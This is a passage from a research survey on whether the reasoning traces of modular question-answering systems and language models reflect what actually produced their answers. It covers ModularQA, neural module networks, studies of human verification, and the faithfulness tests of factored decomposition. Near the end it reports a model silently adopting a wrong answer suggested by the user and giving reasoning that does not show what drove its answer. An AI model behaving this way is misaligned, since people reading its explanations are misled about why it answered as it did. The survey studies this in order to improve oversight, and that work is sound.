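| HotpotQA, all | 61.8 | 57.5 | 4.3 |

The loss on comparison questions is much larger than the others, probably because the penalty for new words cannot distinguish between chains that use the same words but reverse the comparison. For the question about which ancestral group is smaller, the search can produce both `if_then(12.2 < 6.1, Irish, Italian)` and `if_then(12.2 > 6.1, Irish, Italian)`. Without the scorer, the system would have to pick one more or less arbitrarily, and its 58.3 percent is not far above what guessing between two options would give.

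If this explanation is right, the scorer often determines the direction of the comparison, and therefore the answer. A reader who sees only the winning trace would naturally assume that the generator translated "smaller" into "<".

Because the scorer was trained only on whether final answers were right, it may rank chains partly by how suitable their answers look and give less weight to the steps. If so, ModularQA would partly be choosing an answer and showing the steps that came with it, which is closer to after-the-fact justification than the design suggests. Khot and colleagues did not examine what the scorer relies on.

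The paper does report that in 5 of the 30 wrong answers on DROP, the search had found a correct decomposition but the scorer ranked an incorrect one higher. (The main text attributes half of the decomposition errors to this cause, but the detailed breakdown in the appendix gives 5 of 16.) In those five cases, the user would have seen a bad trace with no sign that the system had also produced a good one.

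The displayed steps are still accurate, because the system did run the winning chain and that chain produced the output. But they don't show how close the decision was. A developer could easily add this by showing the runner-up chains with their scores. A user who saw that the opposite comparison had scored almost as well would know which step to check.

### Steps that may do nothing

The traces that Khot and colleagues published include one for a question about which British actor, born on 10 July 1977, starred in *12 Years a Slave*:

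| Sub-question | Sub-answer |
|---|---|
| Who stars in 12 Years a Slave? | Chiwetel Ejiofor |
| Who is the British actor born 10 July 1977? | Chiwetel Umeadi Ejiofor |

The following analysis is based on this published example, not on an experiment. The complex question sets two conditions, one about the film and one about the actor's nationality and date of birth. The second sub-question does not contain the first sub-answer, and no component compares the two names, although the trace reads as if the system had checked both conditions. The output is the second sub-answer, including the middle name that the first lacks.

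Suppose the extractor had answered the first sub-question with another member of the cast, and the generator had still written the same second sub-question. The extractor would then have given the same answer to the second sub-question, because its input would have been the same. Changing the result of the step about the film would therefore not have changed the output.

The first step could still have affected the answer in less visible ways. A different name might have led the generator to write a different second sub-question. The chain scorer also takes both names as input and may give higher scores to chains in which they agree. Replacing the first sub-answer and rerunning the generator and scorer could settle this by showing whether the output changes, but Khot and colleagues do not report such an intervention.

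The example is probably not an isolated case, because the generator's training data included conjunction chains, in which the second sub-question can be answered without the first.

In the trace about Tony Robinson, by contrast, the first sub-question is who wrote the sitcom *Maid Marian and her Merry Men*, and the answer, Robinson's name, appears in the second sub-question, about children's books. The complex question doesn't mention Robinson and the generator isn't given a passage, so the name very likely came from the first sub-answer. The first step could therefore affect the output through the second sub-question, but only if the extractor used the name.

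An idle step can still be useful to the reader. In the *12 Years a Slave* trace, two separate questions led to the same person, which is good evidence that the answer is right. The trace is also valid, because both sub-answers are true and together they satisfy the question. A reader can also spot the missing connection by checking whether each sub-answer appears in the later sub-questions.

Research on a different kind of text gives some reason to doubt that readers can tell which steps in a trace affected later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people studied the step-by-step text that two reasoning models had written for school mathematics problems. The researchers had removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence, to find out which removals changed it. Participants saw the later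 sentence with four earlier ones and had to pick the one whose removal had changed it. They were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 percent, and nobody reached 50 percent.

In one of these problems, a man runs sprints of 60 metres, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." An earlier sentence already states the length and looks like the obvious source, but removing it changed nothing.

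Levy and colleagues studied models that write everything in one context, where any sentence can influence any later one and the text doesn't show which did. ModularQA's sub-models have far fewer inputs, and readers can see all of them except the passage, so their task is easier. Levy and colleagues' study still shows that people can easily follow a text and be wrong about which parts affected the rest.

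### How people rated ModularQA's traces

Khot and colleagues checked ModularQA's traces on a sample of 20 questions each from DROP and HotpotQA. The system answered 28 of the 40 correctly, and the researchers themselves judged the traces valid for 26 of those, or 93 percent, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 98 percent. The 93 percent figure leaves out the 12 questions the system got wrong, where a user most needs the trace to reveal a problem.

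Two recent audits of decompositions written by language models have larger samples. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) studies systems that turn questions into database queries. Its annotators labelled 258 sub-questions and found that every sub-question was valid in 76 of 82 questions (93 percent). *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that 103 of 120 decompositions (86 percent) were valid. The corresponding intervals are about 85 to 97 percent and 78 to 91 percent, so all three results are compatible with a true rate in the high eighties.

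However, they do not measure quite the same thing. Both audits judged sub-questions without the sub-answers and included questions whether or not the final answer was correct. *Rethinking Decomposition* also warns that valid sub-questions can still be incomplete, in the wrong order, or combined wrongly.

Khot and colleagues then had crowdworkers compare ModularQA's traces with those of DecompRC, the earlier HotpotQA system. They used the human-written decompositions in BREAK to screen out questions that need a list or a true-or-false judgement, which ModularQA cannot handle. This left 253 questions. DecompRC answered 79 of them in a single step and so produced no chain, ModularQA failed on another 12, and both failed on 3. That leaves 159 questions, but the study used 155, and the paper doesn't account for the other four.

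The researchers also edited the traces to make them look alike. They put ModularQA's text in lower case, since DecompRC's already was, and rewrote symbolic expressions in ordinary language. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided:

| Question to the crowdworkers | ModularQA | DecompRC | Share for ModularQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose answer do you trust more? | 105 | 50 | 67.7 |
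| Whose explanation do you understand better? | 121 | 34 | 78.1 |
| Whose explanation do you prefer overall? | 106 | 49 | 68.4 |

The preference is clear, but the sample favoured ModularQA, since it contained only questions within that system's range. Because of the editing, the ratings don't apply to expressions such as `if_then(12.2 < 6.1, Irish, Italian)` as the system produces them.

More importantly, these ratings measure plausibility. The crowdworkers read two texts and had no access to either system, so they would have had no reason to rate ModularQA's traces differently if an unrelated black-box model had produced the same answers. The question about trust doesn't help either, because the results don't show whether the answers people trusted were right. DecompRC's sub-questions are often ungrammatical, which alone could explain much of the difference in ratings. DecompRC also passes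 its sub-questions to a reading-comprehension model, so its traces are not obviously less faithful than ModularQA's.

### Whether decompositions help people catch wrong answers

A trace is most valuable when the answer is wrong and the user can tell. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tested this on HotpotQA in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. T5, a black-box model, answered each complex question directly and was then given sub-questions to answer. These sub-questions and sub-answers were not a trace, because T5 had not used them to answer the complex question.

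An odd sub-answer was still a sign that the main answer might be wrong. When T5 had answered the complex question correctly, it also answered 85 percent of the sub-questions correctly, compared with 64 percent when its main answer was wrong.

Fifty participants judged whether T5's answers were right for 100 questions, of which T5 had answered exactly half correctly. Depending on the condition, they saw the question and answer alone or with additional material. In a second experiment, 30 other participants judged 60 of the same questions with sub-questions from three existing systems. The last column of the table follows approximately from the other two, because half of the answers were wrong:

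| Shown with the question and T5's answer | Judgements correct (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 58.2 | 83.5 | 33 |
| high-quality sub-questions | 56.6 | 79.3 | 34 |
| high-quality sub-questions and T5's sub-answers | 63.5 | 82.1 | 45 |
| ModularQA's sub-questions and T5's sub-answers | 58.3 | 69.2 | 47 |
| DecompRC's sub-questions and T5's sub-answers | 57.7 | 64.6 | 51 |
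| sub-questions from the system of Perez and colleagues, and T5's sub-answers | 53.1 | 54.1 | 52 |

When people saw good sub-questions and sub-answers, they caught about 45 percent of the wrong answers instead of 33 percent, and accepted almost as many right ones. This is a real gain, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The sub-questions did not help without the sub-answers.

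The high-quality sub-questions came from the procedure that Khot and colleagues used to build ModularQA's training data. That procedure starts from the correct final answer, which a system doesn't have when it answers a new question. With the sub-questions that ModularQA itself generated, people's overall accuracy at judging answers was 58.3 percent, practically the same as with no sub-questions. They became more suspicious, catching more wrong answers but also rejecting many more right ones. The comparison between the two experiments is rough because the participants were different and the second experiment covered fewer questions.

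Xie and colleagues asked another 30 people to rank the sources of sub-questions and sub-answers. ModularQA came first for informativeness in 36.5 percent of the rankings and DecompRC in 6.1 percent, which confirms the preference that Khot and colleagues had found. Yet people's judgements were 58.3 percent accurate with ModularQA and 57.7 percent accurate with DecompRC, a difference that was not statistically significant.

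No participant in this study had the passage, the sub-answers and the answer to the complex question together, as a user of ModularQA normally would. In the conditions above, participants did not have the passage, so they could not check any sub-answer against it. Another group had the passage and the sub-answers, but not T5's answer to the complex question.

Two studies of database queries come closer to that situation, because the participants could read everything they had to judge. They had to decide whether a language model had correctly translated a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023), four experienced software engineers judged about 20 difficult queries, half shown in SQL and half as a plan of numbered steps. They judged 67 percent of the plans correctly and 34 percent of the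 SQL queries.

Nearly all of that gain came from recognising correct queries, where accuracy rose from 25 to 79 percent. On incorrect queries it rose only from 50 to 53 percent. With four participants these numbers are very uncertain, but they illustrate how overall accuracy can rise even when an explanation does little to help people spot errors.

The second study had a much better result. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2026) presents DecoVal, a system that splits a query into smaller blocks and writes a separate requirement for each one. Twenty students who knew SQL each judged one whole query and one decomposed query. They rejected incorrect queries in 10 of 11 cases with the blocks, compared with 4 of 11 without them. In nine of those 10 rejections, the student identified the faulty block or one that used its result. Everyone accepted the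 correct queries in both formats. The study used only four different incorrect queries, so the effect could easily be larger or smaller on others.

The share of wrong answers or queries that people caught varies widely across the three studies:

| Study | Without decomposition (%) | With decomposition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, good sub-questions and sub-answers | 33 | 45 |
| *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* | 50 | 53 |
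| Zhang and colleagues | 36 | 91 |

A likely reason for DecoVal's advantage is that people had to say whether each block met its requirement, whereas the engineers in the earlier study read a plan and gave one verdict on the whole.

DecoVal also has a guarantee that ModularQA lacks. Its blocks must recombine into a query equivalent to the original, errors included, so people see everything that affects the result. If every block meets its requirement, and the requirements fit together, the whole query is correct. In the *12 Years a Slave* trace, however, both sub-answers can be right without the last one satisfying the complex question, for example if another British actor was born on the same day.

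Even DecoVal can hide errors in how the steps fit together. In a larger experiment, language models acting as judges caught 97 of 243 incorrect queries when they checked the blocks and 61 when they checked the whole query. But they missed 13 of those 61 when checking the blocks. In one case, each block looked right by itself, but the first kept rows that had no match and a later one turned them into extra rows in the result. Zhang and colleagues caught more errors when they rejected a query if either view revealed a problem, which suggests showing users the complex question and the trace together and asking about both.

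The way a trace is presented also affects how well readers can check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems. They found the exact faulty step in 66.1 percent of cases with an ordinary chain of thought, and in 85.2 percent with a diagram that linked each value to the values it came from. Such a diagram would make an idle step in a modular trace easy to spot, because no line would lead from it to the output.

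Zhou and colleagues also report that students correctly labelled whole solutions as right or wrong 73.5 percent of the time with the chain of thought and 80.6 to 85.6 percent of the time with three interactive formats. These figures are harder to interpret because nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90 percent. No group saw only the answers, so the study compares ways of showing steps but doesn't test whether showing steps is better than showing none.

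Decomposition can also help people repair a faulty solution. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, split programs written by language models into pieces chosen to be easy to fix. With this help, non-experts solved 33.3 percent more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast.

The main risk is that people stop checking. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers judged whether claims were true using a search engine and, in some cases, a list of questions and answers about the claim. The lists raised their accuracy by 10 percent. But with the highest-quality lists, which were written by people, about 45 percent of the crowdworkers did not search at all, and accuracy was lower without a search.

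## When a module does not perform the step it is named for

A reader who checks a trace has to assume that each component carried out the step shown beside it. Researchers tested this assumption on neural module networks, an older kind of modular system, and found that it was often false. Each module in these systems is a small neural network named for the step it should perform, such as `find` or `filter`. The modules usually learn only from the final answers, which can be right even if a module does something other than its name suggests.

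### How a module network answers a question

A parser first turns the question into a program. If the question asks how many black dogs are in a picture, the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, which the network runs from the inside out. An object detector has already proposed boxes around things in the image. `find` gives each box a probability of containing a dog, `filter` lowers the probability for dogs that are not black, and `count` turns the resulting probabilities into a number.

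Gupta, Lin and colleagues built similar modules for DROP in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019). To answer one of their questions, "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", `find` spreads probability over the words in the passage that mention field goals, and `filter` keeps those from the second quarter. Then `find-max-num` selects the one with the largest number, and `relocate` moves the probability to the kicker.

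The modules exchange probabilities so that training can reach all of them. For example, a module that compares two uncertain numbers N₁ and N₂ does not settle on the most likely values. It adds up the probabilities of all pairs in which the first number is smaller:

P(N₁ < N₂) = sum of P(N₁ = a) × P(N₂ = b) over all pairs with a < b

If N₁ is 5 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2, and N₂ is certainly 7, the result is 0.8. A small change in an earlier module's output changes this result slightly, so training can calculate how to adjust each module to make the right answer more likely. ModularQA's calculator receives a single value for each number, so training cannot use its result to adjust earlier modules in this way.

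Andreas and colleagues wrote that specialisation in their jointly trained modules "arises naturally from the training objective". A follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), also trained the component that assembles the modules. The original network could also bypass its modules, because it combined their output with predictions from a separate network that read only the question and could guess "brown" for the color of a bear without using the image.

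### How `find` takes over the work of `filter`

The table uses an invented example, an image of two black dogs, a brown dog and a black cat. It compares modules that do what their names suggest with a pair in which `find` has learned to look for black dogs. A 1 means that the module selects the object.

| Object | `find[dogs]`, as named | `filter[black]`, as named | `find[dogs]`, collapsed | `filter[black]`, collapsed |
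|---|---|---|---|---|
| first black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| brown dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| black cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions count two black dogs, so training on the final answer does not favor either one. The fault appears only when another program uses `find` differently. If the question were how many dogs there are, the collapsed version would answer two instead of three.

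The same thing can happen with text. Gupta and colleagues give the example "how many yards was the shortest goal?" The answer provides feedback only about the shortest goal, so the module that should return the lengths of all the goals may learn to return just that one. The next module, which should find the minimum, then has only one number to choose from.

Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines it as reaching accurate answers that comply with the rules while linking the concepts to the wrong things. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) notes that a driving system can confuse pedestrians with red lights and make bad decisions only in unfamiliar situations where the distinction matters. Even exhaustive training data may not prevent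 this, because a correct system and a faulty one can give the same answer on every example.

A few labels for the intermediate steps can help much more. If a system learns to read handwritten digits only from the sums of pairs, a sum of 10 could come from any of nine ordered pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves this ambiguity with one labelled image per digit.

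### Testing modules one at a time

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) carried out the first systematic test of individual modules, whereas earlier studies had mostly inspected a few examples. They call a network module-wise faithful if its modules return what a person reading the program would expect. They gave the networks the correct programs so that parsing mistakes would not affect the results.

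Human annotations can serve as a reference here, despite Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-made reference explanations, because the explanation is the program itself, and it is only useful if a reader can predict from it what each module returns. The annotations record that prediction. However, the measure does not distinguish a module that doesn't perform its own step from one that attempts it and fails. `find` scored 0.71 out of 1 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, probably because safety pins are rare in the data, not because another module was finding them instead.

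The image test uses NLVR2, a dataset in which a system decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Experts drew the correct boxes for each module in 536 examples. A box that a module selects counts as correct if its overlap with an expert's box is more than half of the total area the two cover. F1 works as it does for answers, but with boxes instead of words and on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the object detector misses some objects, even perfect modules would reach an F1 of only 0.89.

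For DROP, annotators marked the stretches of text that each module should select in 215 questions. The score measures how far the module's probabilities deviate from these annotations, so lower is better:

deviation = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ)

Here Pᵢ is the total probability that the module gives to the words in stretch i. Suppose a passage mentions three touchdowns. With natural logarithms, a `find` module that gives each one a third of the probability scores 3.3, the best possible result. If it gives 0.98 to the longest touchdown and 0.01 to each of the others, it scores 9.2. The best possible score depends on the number of stretches, so the measure is suitable for comparing networks on the same questions, but a score doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a percentage does.

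### What made the image modules more faithful

All the image networks build on LXMERT, a black-box model that processes text and images together and is 71.7 percent accurate by itself. Subramanian and colleagues compared several versions:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| flexible `count` | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| `count` that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| restricted `count` | 69.6 | 0.28 |
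| restricted `count`, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| restricted `count`, pre-trained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| restricted `count`, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The first network is the most accurate of the six and almost matches the black-box model, but its modules rarely select the right objects. Its `count` module receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, and is powerful enough to locate and count the objects itself. In one published example, the probabilities from `find` are meaningless for most boxes, yet `count` returns the correct answer, three. Because the answer barely depends on `find` and `filter`, they get little useful feedback.

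A `count` module that only adds up probabilities has to rely on the earlier modules, but it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one object. The restricted version of `count` learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore improbable ones. It has fewer than 300 adjustable parameters and no access to the visual features, so it cannot do the work of `find`.

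Contextual word vectors cause a different problem. LXMERT represents each word as a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" can therefore encode that the car is red, and `find[car]` can select only red cars before `filter[red]` runs. In another example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in an image, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and these llamas were not eating. The remedy was to blank out all the words that a module is not supposed to use, and only then compute the vectors. This change by itself lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

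Pre-training did not have this drawback. The researchers first trained `find` and `filter` on another dataset with labelled objects, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?" Together, the two changes raised faithfulness to 0.47 out of a possible 0.89. Faithfulness also improved when the researchers stopped penalising boxes that narrowly missed the required overlap, from 0.25 for the first network to 0.62 for the last.

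Not every module improved. The score for `relocate`, which moves from an object to something related, such as from a dog to its tongue, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. This module often deals with very small objects, whose boxes are hard to match.

### The catch-all module and the results on DROP

DROP contains many questions that no combination of the available modules can answer. For example, "Who caught the most touchdown passes?" requires a separate count for each player. A developer can add a catch-all module, which extracts an answer from the passage without any intermediate steps. But a program with only this module doesn't explain the answer, and the other modules learn nothing from that question. The network that encodes the text for all the modules also learns to do the reasoning internally.

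Leaving out the catch-all module also has a drawback. Gupta and colleagues found that when a program cannot express the reasoning a question requires, training changes its modules to compensate, which makes them worse at their own steps. The researchers therefore trained only on questions the modules could handle.

Subramanian and colleagues measured these effects on DROP:

| Training | Answer F1 | Deviation |
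|---|---|---|
| no example programs, with catch-all module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| no example programs, without catch-all module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| example programs and module supervision | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

Removing the catch-all module made the other modules more faithful but lowered F1 by 2.7 points. Giving the network 4,000 example programs during training taught it which modules to use but did not make the modules perform their steps. With example programs alone, the network had the highest deviation of the five.

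Module supervision was much more effective. It uses a simple rule to guess what the modules for numbers and dates should return. For a question about the longest touchdown, the rule finds every mention of "touchdown" and takes the number nearest to each. The deviation of `find` also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, although the rule does not directly supervise its output. Answer F1 rose by only 0.4 points, so answer scores alone would have shown almost no benefit.

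The last row shows what happens when a necessary step has no module. Without `find-max-num`, a program for finding the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, so `find` also has to select the longest one. Subramanian and colleagues describe 8.4 as a deterioration, which makes sense only in comparison with 6.5, so this network presumably had module supervision too.

### Whether faithful modules generalise better

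On images, Subramanian and colleagues found that the least faithful of three networks tended to do best on programs unlike those in training. These programs were longer, used `filter` more often, or combined `filter` with a module for relations for the first time. The result is unexpected because a module that performs its own step should also work in new combinations.

The result on DROP was the opposite. The researchers trained a network on questions that require a maximum or "greater than", then tested it on questions that require a minimum or "less than", giving it the correct programs. Module supervision raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. This fits the earlier explanation, since a module that has learned to return only the longest field goal can't help find the shortest.

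Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. The DROP experiment compared the same network with and without supervision, while the image experiment compared different designs, and the more faithful ones were less accurate to begin with. Even the best image network was far from faithful.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) provide further evidence from DROP in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*. They paired questions about the same passage that share a step, such as "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "What were the field goals?", and penalised the network if `find` returned different results for the shared phrase. The second question needs no answer label. The deviation score fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. These deviation scores are not comparable with those in the 2020 study, which used different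 questions. On two kinds of program absent from training, F1 rose from 29.5 to 47.2 and from 55.6 to 62.3.

Unless the pairs are varied, the network learns another shortcut. In a smaller experiment, Gupta and colleagues paired only questions about maxima and counts. `find` could satisfy the penalty by returning the longest field goal every time, and the deviation fell only from 110.4 to 99.2. When they added questions about minima, the deviation fell to 25.9, because no single field goal is both the longest and the shortest.

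### Frozen and jointly trained modules

ModularQA's span extractor is trained on SQuAD 2.0 and then frozen, so answers from DROP and HotpotQA influence the next-question generator and the chain scorer but not the extractor. The extractor therefore cannot gradually take over another component's step, as `find` did. It also receives each sub-question as plain text, whereas the modules in a module network can pick up information about the rest of the question from the word vectors.

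Two steps can still merge if the generator writes a sub-question such as "How many yards was Bironas's longest field goal?" The extractor then has to both find the field goals and compare them. The reader can see this in the trace, whereas `find[dogs]` does not show that the module is selecting black dogs. Freezing the extractor also does not make it reliable, since it may have learned shortcuts from SQuAD, such as choosing a phrase because it is the right type of answer.

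At the end of their paper, Khot and colleagues suggest training the generator and the question-answering models together, which would remove this protection. They would use REINFORCE, a method that makes a system's choices more likely if they led to a reward. The reward here would presumably be for the right final answer. They expect joint training to improve scores and make greedy decoding good enough.

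For example, the correct calculation for the question about Bironas's and Carney's field goals is 40 − 36 = 4. If the extractor answered the two sensible sub-questions with 41 and 37, the calculator would still return 4, and the reward would reinforce both wrong answers. Continuing to train the extractor on SQuAD alongside the reward training could help prevent this, much as module supervision kept the DROP modules closer to performing the steps they were named for.

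### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of joint training on images. In their system, a language model writes a program that calls existing vision models, for example to locate a laptop and then answer whether it is made of plastic. They turned the program into a calculation with probabilities so that they could use the final answers to train the vision models. Accuracy on NLVR2 rose from 73.6 to 81.2 percent.

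The same ambiguity can arise here. One of their questions is whether either a laptop or a chair is made of plastic, and the system combines the two sub-answers as follows:

P(yes) = 1 − (1 − P(laptop is plastic)) × (1 − P(chair is plastic))

If one probability is 0.99 and the other 0.05, the result is about 0.99 whichever way round they are. A training label of "yes" therefore can't show which object is plastic.

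Wan and colleagues write that their method preserves interpretability, but they offer only example cases and counts of error sources as support and did not systematically check the sub-answers behind correct results. In one experiment, they scrambled half of the training programs by changing inputs or swapping modules, and accuracy still rose to 77.8 percent. They present this as robustness to noise, but it could also mean that the vision models learned to produce right answers from wrong steps, although the intact half of the programs may explain the gain. After training on one dataset, the system improved by 4.1 points on another, compared with 1.7 points for a model trained without programs. This gives their interpretation some support because it suggests that the vision models learned reusable skills.

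Researchers have tested intermediate steps more directly in vision-language models that crop and enlarge part of an image before answering. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, used GPT-4o to judge whether any of the crops behind a correct answer contained the object in question. At least one did for only 57 percent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's. Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards the final answer but not tool use. They trained their own model, CodeV, with an added reward for useful crops.

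A good crop is of little use if the model misreads it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced each model's first crop with one that either contained the target or did not, then checked whether the model's next piece of reasoning was correct about what the crop contained:

| Model | Reports an absent target (%) | Overlooks a visible target (%) |
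|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
| FaithTWI, from Zhao and colleagues | 2.2 | 8.7 |

CodeV's reward improved the choice of crop, but the model usually answered that the target was not there. As with `relocate` in the image networks, better training for one step did not fix the next step.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training of DeepEyes to see how the problem develops. Its accuracy without the cropping tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, while the share of crops in which it reported a target that was absent rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. As the model learned to answer from the whole image, it needed the crops less. The cropping tool worked as intended throughout, so a fixed tool does not guarantee a faithful step if another component can reach the answer without it. ModularQA is less exposed to this problem because its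 generator has no access to the passage and its output has to come from a sub-model.

To train FaithTWI, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly selected questions that the current model answered more accurately when it received the correct crop. They also rewarded it for answering without the tool when it could reliably do so. Accuracy on a visual search benchmark rose from 78.5 to 90.1 percent, so in this case more faithful steps did not make the answers less accurate. FaithTWI was less reliable with crops it had chosen itself, and reported the target as present in 18.2 percent of those that missed it.

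## Whether the sub-answers drive the final answer in language models

ModularQA outputs its last sub-answer as the final answer. Its symbolic calculator has no access to the complex question, so a final calculation can't bypass the trace. In language-model systems, the same model usually writes and answers the sub-questions, then answers the complex question with the sub-answers added to its input. It can use the sub-answers, or it can answer from the question and its own memory without using them.

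A reader can't tell from the trace alone whether a model used its sub-answers to reach the final answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The sub-answers are 1996 and 2004, and the final answer is yes. A model could reach this answer by comparing the dates or by already knowing which band is older. An experimenter can test this by changing 1996 to 2006, which should make a model that relies on the trace switch its answer to no.

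*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the two extremes. Let q be the question, t the written step, and A(q, t) the model's answer:

- **Stepwise reasoning:** A(q, t) = g(t) for every q and t, where g(t) is the correct result of continuing from the step.
- **Skip-step reasoning:** A(q, t) = h(q) for every q and t, where h(q) is the correct answer to the question.

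When the step fits the question, g(t) and h(q) are the same, so only a mismatched pair can show which one the model computes. These definitions fit real questions only loosely. A model given only the dates 1996 and 2004 can't determine whether to answer "before" or "after", so the final step needs the complex question too. But access to that question means the model can answer without using the sub-answers.

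### The three stages of factored decomposition

Factored decomposition limits where the complex question appears. Radhakrishnan and colleagues divide it into three stages:

1. **Decomposition.** The model receives the complex question and its answer options and writes a list of sub-questions. A sub-question can refer to the answer of another one.
2. **Sub-question answering.** The model answers each sub-question that doesn't depend on a missing answer, each time in a new context without the complex question. It then updates the list by copying, deleting or filling in the remaining sub-questions. These two stages alternate until the model writes an end marker.
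3. **Recomposition.** The model receives the complex question again, with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and chooses an option.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how answering sub-questions separately, as other prompted decomposers also do, affects faithfulness. They compared factored decomposition, which works this way, with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method in which the model writes the sub-questions, their answers and the final answer in one context.

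All the results come from one model of the Claude 1.3 generation, which Anthropic released in 2023, so they are dated. The test used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tasks: the yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA; StrategyQA, whose questions don't spell out the necessary steps; OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science; and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

| | No reasoning, with examples | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
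|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Chain of thought was more accurate than answering without reasoning, but factored decomposition lost about two thirds of that gain. One cause, visible in its traces, is that the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the complex question, got no useful answer, and asked it again without fixing it.

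### What the truncation and corruption tests measure

For the truncation test, the researchers cut off each trace after every step in turn and had the model answer from what was left. The score is roughly the share of these answers that differ from the answer with the full trace, averaged over all cut-off points. The model usually reached its final answer early with chain of thought but needed more of the trace with factored decomposition.

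The model may still use the later steps of a trace even if it gives the same answer when the trace is cut short. It got 79.7 percent of the questions right without any reasoning and 86.0 percent with chain of thought, so it must have answered at least 65.7 percent correctly both ways. For those questions, removing the trace need not change the answer, even if the model normally works through the steps. The order of the steps also matters, because the model often began a decomposition with a general question about the topic, and a trace cut off at that point contains little that could settle the answer.

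The corruption test is closer to the example with the two bands. In a separate context, the model added a mistake to one step of a finished trace. It then rewrote everything after that step and answered again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated this for three randomly chosen steps per trace.

If adding a mistake to the trace changes the final answer, the trace had some effect on it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because some mistakes don't affect the right answer. If the mistake is that The Shins formed in 1998, for example, the right answer is still yes, since 1998 is also before 2004. The model may also correct an early mistake when it rewrites the later steps. A perfectly faithful system could therefore score well below 100 percent. Nobody knows what it would score on these questions, so the 33.6 percent for factored decomposition is mainly useful in comparison with the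 9.6 percent for chain of thought.

Most of that gain comes from the format. Writing the reasoning as sub-questions and sub-answers in one context raised the share of changed answers by 19.1 points, and using separate contexts added another 4.9. For truncation, most of the gain came from separating the contexts, which added 8.8 points, while the format added 0.9.

### What the suggested answer reveals

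In another test, the user's message said a wrong option was probably correct and asked for the model's opinion. If the model adopts the suggestion without mentioning it, its explanation is incomplete. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the suggestion mentioned in a trace, so they treated the loss of accuracy as a measure of unfaithfulness.

Here, decomposition in one context reduced accuracy by 29.1 points, a larger loss than with chain of thought or with no reasoning. Factored decomposition, which answers each sub-question in a separate context, reduced the loss to 9.2 points, since the suggestion could reach a sub-answer only if the sub-question repeated it. With the suggestion present, factored decomposition was the most accurate method, at about 72.6 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for chain of thought and 56.5 percent for decomposition in one context.

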